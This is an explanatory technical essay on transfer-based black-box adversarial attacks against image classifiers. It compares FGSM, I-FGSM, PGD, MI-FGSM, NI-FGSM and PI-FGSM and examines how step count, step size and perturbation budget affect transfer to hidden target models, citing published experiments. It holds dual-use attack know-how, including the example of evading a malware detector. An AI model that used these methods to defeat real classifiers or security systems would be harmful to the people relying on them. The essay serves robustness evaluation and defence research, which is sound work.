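# How Strong to Make the White-Box Attack on a Surrogate Model in Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks

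## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and the meaning of attack strength

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns images. A photograph of a washing machine with a faint pattern added still looks like a washing machine to a person, but the classifier labels it as something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that examples built to fool one neural network often fool another, even when the second network has a different architecture or was trained on different images. Researchers call this transferability.

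A transfer attack has two stages. The attacker first computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model, whose parameters are known, and then presents those examples to a target model, whose parameters are hidden. In the first stage, the attacker decides how far the image may change, how many steps to take, and when to stop. The attacker can check these decisions only against the surrogate, although the attack's success is measured on the target.

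### What the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the attacker has chosen a particular wrong class in advance. The usual limit on capability is that the change to the input must stay small.

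Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how fast, and in which direction, the model's error changes as each pixel changes. Black-box attackers lack this access, but some can still send inputs to the target model and read its outputs. Query-based attacks use those outputs to estimate the gradients or to search for adversarial inputs without them.

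Queries can also help build a surrogate. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, sent 800 queries to each of two commercial classifiers, trained a simple logistic regression model on the answers, and made adversarial examples on that model. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) distinguishes this setting, a black box that accepts probes, from a complete black box that accepts none.

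The relevant threat model is the strict one used in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), where the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates but cannot query the target while making the examples. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of a malware writer who wants to evade a victim's detection system but cannot test the malware on it first. The attacker can download a pretrained model as the surrogate or train one on data similar to the target's.

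*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that attacks can transfer to a target the attacker never touches because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. On this view, a perturbation only needs to be large enough and point roughly in the direction that increases the target's loss (a positive dot product with the target's gradient).

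Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by making adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an example, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

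*Contract And Conquer* (2026) lists as an important drawback of transfer attacks that they are not guaranteed to succeed, a drawback they share with other known black-box methods.

### The attack as a maximisation problem

Let x be an image, y its true class, and f the surrogate. Let J(x, y) be the surrogate's loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The standard choice is cross-entropy, which equals −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. An untargeted attack then looks for an altered image x′ that solves

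maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. Four norms are common. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel value by +8, a second by −8 and leaves the rest alone. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 8. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, about 11.3. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 16, and the L0 norm is the number of changed values, 2. The set of all images within ε of x is called a norm ball. Under L∞ it is a box, because each pixel value may move independently by up to ε in either direction.

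Now let g be the target, and suppose the attacker makes n examples x′₁, …, x′ₙ. Two rates describe the outcome:

surrogate success rate = (number of i with f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

transfer rate = (number of i with g(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

For a targeted attack, the condition is that the model outputs the chosen class. The target model g appears in the second rate but not in the maximisation, so the attacker optimises the loss on one model and measures success on the other.

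Papers do not all use the same denominator. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, divides by all the examples, as above. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) takes only the examples that fooled the surrogate and reports the fraction that also fool the target.

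Computing the transfer rate over all examples, rather than only those that fooled the surrogate, can change which attack ranks higher. Suppose two attacks are tested on 1,000 images. Attack A fools the surrogate on 800 of them, and 300 of those also fool the target, along with 20 that the surrogate got right. Attack B fools the surrogate on all 1,000 and the target on 350. Over all examples, B has the higher rate, 35% to A's 32%. Among the examples that fooled the surrogate, A has the higher rate, 37.5% to B's 35%. A comparison between a gentle attack and a thorough one therefore depends on which fraction a paper reports. The transfer rate also includes images that the target would have misclassified without an attack, unless the experimenter removes them beforehand.

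### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

Three closely related methods do most of the work in this field. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the first, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), by treating the loss as linear near x. If the loss is linear, each pixel contributes its own change multiplied by its own gradient. With every change capped at ε, the largest total comes from moving each pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

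x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and sign replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. The method needs only one gradient computation per input, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Tiny changes to each pixel can have a large effect because the increase in the loss grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

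Real networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at x can be a poor guide at a distance of ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α and recomputed the gradient each time. This is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The subscript t counts the steps from 0 to T, the total number of steps. Clip brings every pixel value back into the permitted range. For pixels stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, it keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255.

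This example applies the procedure to a single pixel with an original value of 250, using ε = 8 and α = 3. The budget alone would allow values from 242 to 258, but no pixel can exceed 255, so the permitted range is 242 to 255. The gradient signs below are invented.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value before clipping | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 253 | 253 |
| 2 | + | 256 | 255 |
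| 3 | − | 252 | 252 |
| 4 | − | 249 | 249 |
| 5 | − | 246 | 246 |
| 6 | − | 243 | 243 |
| 7 | − | 240 | 242 |

The pixel's value first rises to 255, the top of the brightness scale, then falls to the lower edge of the budget. The sign of its gradient can flip at step 3 because all the other pixels have changed too, which changes the gradient. FGSM would have used only the first sign and left the pixel at 255.

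Step size and step count together determine how far a pixel can move. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 this gives ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the box. Transfer research usually uses ε = 16/255, α = 1.6/255 and T = 10, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues adopt this setting for untargeted attacks. Ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to exactly 16/255, so a pixel reaches the edge only if the sign of its update never changes.

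Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the third method, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

x₀ = x + u, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The vector u is random noise, with each entry drawn from between −ε and ε. Π is projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, projection is the same as clipping, so the random start is the only real difference from I-FGSM. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against counting the two as separate tests of a defence. The random start also lets the attacker run PGD from several starting points and keep the best result. Many later transfer methods keep this structure but change what goes inside the sign function. MI-FGSM, for example, adds momentum from earlier steps.

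### Four things called strength

Papers use the "strength" of an attack to mean at least four different quantities. Mądry and colleagues combine two properties when they define a strong adversarial example as one that fools a model with high confidence and needs only a small perturbation. Elsewhere in the same paper, a stronger adversary is one that maximises the loss better, as PGD does compared with FGSM.

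The simplest measure of attack strength is the perturbation budget ε. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and more. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker chooses ε beforehand, whereas attacks such as C&W and DeepFool search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, so the perturbation size is an output of the attack.

Optimisation effort is the number of steps multiplied by the gradient computations per step and by the number of any restarts. An attack that runs ten steps against four surrogates at once, and averages the gradient over five randomly transformed copies of the image, needs 200 gradient computations, while plain I-FGSM needs ten. Both would appear in a table as "10 iterations". Suya and colleagues also object to the iteration count as a common measure, because a real attacker has limited time but no particular limit on iterations.

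At a fixed perturbation budget, more computation can make a white-box attack considerably stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model, one trained on adversarial examples to resist them, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, which takes 2,000 gradient computations per image.

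The third quantity is the loss or confidence that the attack reaches on the surrogate. An image may barely cross the boundary into a wrong class, or it may lie so far inside that the surrogate gives the true class almost no probability. Some attacks set this explicitly with a confidence margin κ, the lead in logits (class scores before they are converted to probabilities) that the wrong class must have over the runner-up.

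The surrogate success rate comes last. It records only whether each image crossed the boundary, and it cannot rise above 100%.

These quantities can easily diverge. The following invented numbers describe five attacks on the same four images and the same two-class surrogate. The surrogate misclassifies an image when it gives the true class a probability below one half, which corresponds to a loss above log 2, about 0.69.

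| Attack | ε | Gradient computations per image | Loss on the four images | Mean loss | Surrogate success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 8 | 100 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 16 | 10 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| D | 8 | 100 | 18.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 1 of 4 |
| E | 8 | 100 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 of 4 |

Attack B takes ten times the effort of A and lowers the probability of the true class from 37% to 0.7%, but the success rate doesn't change. Attack C reaches the same loss as B with a tenth of the effort but twice the budget. Attack D matches B in budget, effort and mean loss but fools the surrogate on only one image, because nearly all of its loss comes from that image. Attack E uses as much effort as B, but its step size is 0.01, so no pixel can change by more than 1 and most of the budget goes unused.

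Szegedy and colleagues built MNIST examples that fooled their surrogate network every time, with an average distortion of 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second network of the same design, trained on the other half of the data, misclassified 5.9% of them. When they scaled up the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%. The surrogate success rate did not reflect this change because it was already 100% and stayed there. Random noise of the same size caused an error of only 2.7%, so the errors depended on the direction of the perturbation, not just its size.

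Two attacks can be equally strong in all four senses and still produce different images. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image, the final loss values clustered tightly, but the perturbations lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. The surrogate's loss is therefore almost no help in choosing between such perturbations, and it cannot show on its own whether they fool a different model equally often.

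### Why the choice matters for measuring a defence

A defence is robust if no permitted attack defeats it, but nobody can try every attack. The model's accuracy under the attacks tried is therefore only an upper bound on its robustness. If those attacks were weak, the bound is too high. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes the result as a cycle in which researchers propose defences and stronger attacks later bypass them.

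Gradient masking is one known reason a white-box attack can fail on a model that still has adversarial examples. A defence can make the model's gradients vanishingly small, noisy or otherwise useless for finding those examples without removing them. The model then looks robust, but *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that a more sophisticated attacker could still find inputs that fool it.

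Transfer attacks are a good check for gradient masking because they take their gradients from a different model. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model, and examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. These examples should succeed less often than a white-box attack on the defended model. If they succeed more often, something is wrong with the white-box attack. A badly tuned transfer attack will miss gradient masking.

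A defended model's measured accuracy under a transfer attack can vary widely with the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues tested one defended model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale throughout. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box PGD attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack images came from running 7-step PGD on an independently trained copy of the defended model, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on unaltered images. An evaluator who had only the second surrogate might have concluded that the defence was nearly perfect.

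Much of that spread comes from the surrogate, but the attack run on it matters too. The same experiments include a 30-step attack that uses the C&W loss. Applied directly to the defended model, it was somewhat stronger than 7-step PGD, leaving 46.8% accuracy against 50.0%. When both attacks were run on the independent copy and the examples were transferred to the defended model, the C&W attack was weaker, leaving 78.7% accuracy against PGD's 64.2%. On MNIST, going from 40 to 2,000 gradient computations lowered the defended model's white-box accuracy by 3.9 points. When the same two attacks were run on an independent copy and transferred, the accuracies differed by 0.3 points.

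These few comparisons use small images and adversarially trained surrogates and targets, so they don't establish a general rule. If models trained for the same task share most of their weak directions, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, then a stronger attack on one should also work better against the others. But the later steps of a long attack may exploit details specific to the surrogate, and *Contract And Conquer* attributes the modest transfer of gradient-based examples to their being fitted to one model. The practical question is at what point further improvement against the surrogate stops improving the attack on the target.

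## Number of steps, step size and momentum

In early comparisons on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack that needed the least computation transferred best. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used four closely related networks. Two were copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights and a different order of training images, one was an Inception v3 with another activation function, and one was Inception v4. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples from 1,000 images on each network, with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, and tested them on the other three.

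They compared FGSM with I-FGSM, which took 20 steps of size 1, and with a variant of I-FGSM that pushes the image towards the class the surrogate considers least likely. These are the averages over the four surrogates and the twelve pairs of surrogate and target:

| Attack | Surrogate error | Transfer rate, only examples that fooled the surrogate | Transfer rate, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
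| I-FGSM | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| I-FGSM towards the least likely class | 99.5% | 12% | 31% |

Kurakin and colleagues found that the better an attack fooled the surrogate, the worse it transferred, so they recommended single-step attacks for black-box use. They suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to the parameters of one network, but did not study this further. Training a network on one-step adversarial examples did not protect it against iterative ones, but if iterative examples rarely transfer, an attacker without access to the network gains little from them.

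FGSM's lead depends heavily on which examples are counted. It is 15 points among the examples that fooled the surrogate but only 5 points among all examples. Between the two copies of Inception v3, the lead nearly disappears when all examples are counted, at 52% to 51% in one direction and 52% to 50% in the other. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of unaltered photographs, so an attack that did nothing would still score about 22% in the last column. FGSM keeps a clearer lead, 26% to 17%, under a stricter test in which an attack succeeds only if the true class drops out of the target's top five predictions.

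Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, removed the problem of unaltered mistakes by using 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly. They kept ε = 16 and gave the iterative attacks ten steps of 1.6. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
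|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in ten of the twelve pairs of normally trained networks, and both exceptions had Inception v3 as the target. MI-FGSM, the momentum attack that the paper introduced, transferred better than either in every pair, which showed that an attack can be strong on the surrogate and still transfer well. The belief that the two conflict persisted, but only for plain iterative attacks.

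### FGSM and I-FGSM in a recent benchmark

Wang and colleagues found the same ranking in their 2026 benchmark. They made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 images, with the usual budget of 16/255 and, for the iterative attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested these on seven undefended networks (three convolutional networks and four vision transformers) and five defences. The defences were an adversarially trained model, a method that classifies noisy copies of the image, and three methods that try to clean the image before classifying it.

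The benchmark's averages include the surrogate and are therefore a poor measure of transfer, so the last three columns below exclude it. NI-FGSM is a variant of MI-FGSM.

| Attack | Surrogate success | Printed average | 7 undefended targets | 5 defences | All 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 30.3% | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 27.7% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
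| NI-FGSM | 100% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 31.4% | 35.0% |

Excluding the surrogate widens FGSM's lead over I-FGSM from 2.6 points to 7. FGSM is ahead on all twelve targets, although its margin on the adversarially trained model is only 40.0% to 39.7%. All four attacks score within about a point of each other on that model, so it adds almost nothing to the comparison. VGG-16, a convolutional target, misclassified 54.6% of the FGSM examples, more than the 49.2% misclassified by the surrogate used to generate them.

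The benchmark tests only one combination of step count and step size, in which the steps add up to exactly the budget, so these rows do not by themselves confirm the 2016 advice.

### The overfitting explanation

Dong and colleagues explained the ranking by comparing an attack to training a model. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, the target to the test data, and the adversarial example to the model being trained. FGSM underfits because it treats the loss as linear out to ε. When ε is large, this approximation is so poor that FGSM's success rate on the surrogate itself starts to fall as ε grows.

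I-FGSM has the opposite fault, according to this explanation. Models trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each also has small regions near an image where it makes mistakes that other models don't. I-FGSM greedily increases the surrogate's loss at each step, so it easily ends in such a region, at a local maximum of the loss that exists only on the surrogate.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" compares I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on Inception v3 with one to ten steps. As the number of steps rose, I-FGSM's transfer rate gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. This would be expected if I-FGSM's adversarial examples overfit to the surrogate model as steps are added.

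*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives a more detailed account of what an attack might overfit to. A network's gradient can fluctuate sharply between neighbouring points, even when the network is accurate. The losses of two accurate networks should have a similar broad shape, but there is no reason to expect the same small fluctuations in both. An attack that follows one network's gradient exactly will also follow that network's fluctuations.

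They checked this by averaging the surrogate's gradient over many copies of an image with random noise added. The averaged gradient was closer in direction to the target's gradient than the ordinary one was, and averaging over more copies brought it closer still. Part of the surrogate's gradient is therefore specific to the surrogate. The measurement doesn't show that this part harms longer attacks more than shorter ones.

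### Budget that the attack leaves unused

The experiment with one to ten steps confounds the number of steps with step size, because Dong and colleagues set the step size to α = ε/T, which made each step smaller as the number of steps increased. This step size keeps the image inside the budget without clipping, but a pixel doesn't use its full budget if its update changes sign between steps.

Suppose that a pixel's update is positive in u of T steps and negative in the rest. Its final change is

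|u − (T − u)| · ε/T = |2u/T − 1| · ε.

With a step size of α = ε/T and T = 10 steps, a pixel that moves up seven times and down three times has a net change of 0.4ε, while FGSM would move it by the full ε. At ε = 16, that is 6.4 brightness levels instead of 16. Five steps up and five down would leave the pixel where it started. At this step size, a one-step attack always uses the whole budget, and extra steps can only reduce the amount used.

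In the example below, one pixel's gradient signs repeat the made-up sequence + + − + + − + + − +. Clipping keeps the pixel's change within 16.

| Attack | Steps | Step size | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| I-FGSM with α = ε/T | 10 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| I-FGSM with more steps | 25 | 1.6 | 16 |
| I-FGSM with larger steps | 10 | 4 | 16 |

Taking either more steps or larger steps lets the pixel reach the edge. Larger steps are less reliable because the outcome then depends on the order of the signs. If the three minus signs came last, the attack with steps of 4 would push the pixel to 16 and then bring it back to 4.

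In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) varied the number of steps and the step size separately. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and the 1,000-image ImageNet-compatible set from the 2017 adversarial attack competition. The transfer rate rose when they increased either quantity and held the other fixed, and the effect of step size was largest when there were few steps. (The sentence reporting the step-size result has T in place of α, but the quantity varied was the step size, according to the caption of the matching plot.) With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM.

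The usual explanation for I-FGSM's poor performance is that it overfits because it takes too many steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues argue that it takes too few. The two explanations predict opposite effects from adding steps without reducing the step size, and the experiment contradicted the overfitting explanation.

The researchers recognised that unused budget can't be the whole explanation. FGSM already makes the largest L2 perturbation that an L∞ budget allows, so I-FGSM could never overtake it through length alone. Once I-FGSM is no longer short of budget, it must also be finding better directions, and these transfer to the target.

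Zhang and colleagues also recorded where the true class stood in the target's ranking of 1,000 classes after the attack. With a step size of 1/255, the true class fell only to about 15th place on average after 20 steps. Larger steps pushed it to about 40th. The transfer rate doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts even a fall to second place as a success.

### Large steps and the choice of surrogate

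Four years earlier, Wu and colleagues had found that I-FGSM usually wins when its steps are large. They tested six ImageNet networks (two ResNets, two VGGs and two DenseNets) on 5,000 images that all six classified correctly, with ε = 15. Their I-FGSM took five steps of size 5, for a total of 25, so a pixel could move in the opposite direction on one step and still reach the limit of 15.

I-FGSM had a higher transfer rate than FGSM in 22 of the 30 surrogate-target pairs. From DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161, I-FGSM's rate was 73.6% and FGSM's was 38.5%. The gap was smaller from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18, a less similar target, where the rates were 63.8% and 49.3%.

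FGSM did better on the other eight pairs, all of which had a VGG as the surrogate and a ResNet or DenseNet as the target. From VGG-13 to ResNet-18, FGSM reached 35.5% and I-FGSM 26.8%. Between the two VGGs, I-FGSM was ahead by about 30 points.

Wu and colleagues concluded that whether FGSM or I-FGSM works better depends on how similar the surrogate and target are. Similarity alone can't explain the pattern, because it stays the same when the two networks swap roles. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, I-FGSM led by 58.7% to 47.6%, but from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, FGSM led by 19.1% to 15.9%. Something about the VGG surrogates makes the directions that I-FGSM finds on them transfer less well. Noisier gradients could be the reason, but that is a guess.

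Even this exception may depend on the number of steps. In a separate experiment, again with ε = 15, I-FGSM ran for 100 steps of size 1. The transfer rate from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 was 24.1%, higher than both FGSM's 19.1% and the five-step attack's 15.9%. In the opposite direction, the rate was 62.2%, compared with 58.7% for five steps. The two experiments used different images, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that using 100 steps reduced transfer.

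### Momentum

I-FGSM discards each gradient after using it. MI-FGSM keeps a running total instead and moves according to the sign of the total. Starting from g₀ = 0, each step computes

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far with equal weight. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute entries, puts gradients from different steps on the same scale, so that a single unusually large one can't dominate the total. Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 on Inception v3 and found that the transfer rate peaked at about 1. Most later papers use 1.

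The pixel from the earlier example shows what accumulation does. Suppose that its normalised gradients all have the same size, so that they can be written as +1 and −1. The ten signs then give running totals of 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 4. Every total is positive, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up ten times and reaches the full 16, with the same ten steps of 1.6 that left I-FGSM at 6.4. (On a real network the gradients would also change, because the image takes a different path.)

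Momentum therefore offsets much of the harm that the rule α = ε/T does to transfer. Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive perturbations and confirmed that MI-FGSM changes direction less than I-FGSM. They argued that the steadier direction helps the image escape local maxima specific to the surrogate. They also noted that it makes the perturbation larger in L2 norm, which may itself help transfer.

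The drawback of a running total is that early gradients keep influencing later steps. If the three minus signs came first in the example, the totals would be −1, −2, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The pixel would go down five times, stay still once and go up four times, ending at −1.6, whereas I-FGSM would end at +6.4 whatever the order of the signs.

Momentum still helps when the steps are large, so filling the budget is probably not its only benefit. Wu and colleagues added it to their attack with five steps of size 5. The transfer rate from VGG-13 to ResNet-18 was 43.1%, compared with their earlier experiment's 26.8% for plain I-FGSM and 35.5% for FGSM. From ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 it was 65.6%, compared with 49.2% and 41.1%. The images again differed between experiments, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Adding up gradients from several points also averages out some of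 the fluctuations that the surrogate doesn't share with the target.

### Looking ahead

Two further methods change the point at which the attacker computes the gradient. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed an idea from the optimisation of neural networks. Since the accumulated gradient will carry the image onwards anyway, the attacker can jump ahead in that direction first and measure the gradient there. If the slope has changed by then, the attack can correct its course a step earlier. NI-FGSM computes a look-ahead point

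x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

and then proceeds like MI-FGSM, with the gradient at x̃ₜ in place of the gradient at xₜ. The jump only serves to measure the gradient. The actual step still starts from xₜ.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the accumulated gradient is the best direction for the jump. Their alternative, PI-FGSM, uses only the gradient from the previous step. Writing hₜ for the gradient at the look-ahead point, it computes

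x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · hₜ₋₁, hₜ = ∇ₓJ(x̃ₜ, y),

and adds hₜ to the running total in the usual way. All three momentum methods need one gradient computation per step, the same as I-FGSM. The name PI-FGSM also belongs to an unrelated "patch-wise" attack, and the row with that label in the 2026 benchmark refers to the patch-wise one.

If the NI-FGSM formula is implemented literally, its look-ahead jump is negligible. The formula divides the gradient by its L1 norm. A 299 × 299 image in three colours has 268,203 values, so the entries of the divided gradient average 1/268,203 in size. With α = 1.6, the jump after the first step would move each pixel by only about six millionths of a brightness level. Dividing by the mean absolute entry instead gives a jump of about α. This change does not affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient.

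In the 2021 experiments of Wang and colleagues, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, ε = 16/255 and ten steps, the average success rates were:

| Attack | 3 normally trained targets | 3 adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.4% | 8.4% |
| I-FGSM | 18.3% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.9% | 11.2% |
| NI-FGSM | 47.8% | 10.8% |
| PI-FGSM | 56.1% | 12.0% |

Every iterative attack in the table fooled the surrogate on all 1,000 images, so the surrogate success rate can't be used to rank them. Looking ahead raised the success rate by 7 to 15 points on the normally trained targets but barely changed it on the adversarially trained ones. The pattern was the same in the 2026 benchmark, where NI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by three points on undefended networks and matched it on the defences.

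### How many steps momentum attacks can use

All of these comparisons stop at ten steps. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) plots the transfer rates of MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM well beyond that, using 5,000 ImageNet images, ε = 16/255 and four surrogates.

The transfer rates of all three attacks levelled off within about ten steps. More steps did not necessarily help and sometimes lowered the rate. This pattern held for all four surrogates, and also when the target was a vision transformer or PubDef, a model trained specifically to resist transfer attacks. The researchers call this overfitting and point out that earlier papers missed it because they ran only a few steps.

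The same curves show that looking ahead doesn't always help. PI-FGSM did better than MI-FGSM, but NI-FGSM did so only during the first steps. NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM differ only in how many past gradients determine the jump, so Zhao and colleagues varied that number from 1 (PI-FGSM) to 100 (NI-FGSM). Using one gradient worked best, and the transfer rate fell as they included more.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. It plots the surrogate's loss around finished adversarial examples and finds that MI-FGSM tends to end on high but narrow peaks. There, a small shift in the loss surface, such as the difference between one model and another, can undo most of the increase in loss that the attack achieved. An example on a lower but broader peak would transfer better.

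This seems to conflict with the original argument that momentum helps an attack escape poor local maxima, but both can be true at different stages. Over the first few steps, the accumulated gradient carries the image past small irregularities in the loss. It also uses up the perturbation budget quickly, since most pixels keep moving in the same direction. After that, the perturbation can hardly grow, and further steps can only rearrange it to fit the surrogate better. No experiment here tests this sequence directly, but it would explain why plain I-FGSM keeps improving for longer, because it still has budget left after ten small steps.

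Zhang and colleagues had also tested momentum, but they concluded that adding steps improves transfer until it reaches a plateau. Neither this plateau nor the slow decline in the other paper gives an attacker who uses momentum a reason to run hundreds of steps in an untargeted attack.

Momentum's advantage over the plain attack also looks smaller in Zhao and colleagues' experiments than in the 2026 benchmark. For transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, the benchmark reports 17.7% for I-FGSM and 37.4% for MI-FGSM, more than twice as high. For the same architectures and budget, Zhao and colleagues report 43.6% for PGD, 55.8% for MI-FGSM, 60.4% for NI-FGSM and 66.0% for PI-FGSM.

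The absolute rates are not comparable because the images differ and the trained networks may differ. The number of steps is still a likely cause of the narrower gap. Zhao and colleagues gave the momentum attacks ten steps, where they peak, and most other iterative attacks 50. If PGD also had 50, it had enough steps to use the budget that ten-step I-FGSM leaves unused.

### Which settings gain from more steps

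The results conflict less after accounting for αT/ε, the total distance the steps could cover divided by the budget. When this ratio is 1, a pixel can use the full budget only if every step moves it in the same direction, while a larger ratio leaves room for reversals.

| Experiment | Surrogate | Steps and step size | αT/ε | FGSM against I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | One network | 10 of 1.6 | 1 | FGSM ahead in 10 of 12 pairs |
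| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50 | 10 of 1.6 | 1 | FGSM ahead on 12 of 12 targets |
| Kurakin and colleagues | One network | 20 of 1 | 1.25 | FGSM ahead by 5 points on average |
| Wu and colleagues | One network | 5 of 5 | 1.67 | I-FGSM ahead in 22 of 30 pairs |
| Dong and colleagues | Three networks together | 10 of 1.6 | 1 | I-FGSM ahead on 4 of 4 targets |

For attacks on a single surrogate, I-FGSM does better as the ratio grows. The experiments used different networks, so the trend across rows is only suggestive, but it agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found when they varied the step size and number of steps within one experiment.

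The last row is an exception to the pattern. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the combination and tested the examples on a fourth. With the same ten steps of 1.6, I-FGSM beat FGSM on every target, including by 72.1% to 45.7% on Inception v3 and by 43.5% to 35.9% on ResNet-152. Overfitting is the better explanation for this result. A pocket that exists in only one network contributes less to the average of three, so progress against the combination is more likely to carry over to other networks. Steadier gradient signs might also contribute, but the paper doesn't report how often the signs changed.

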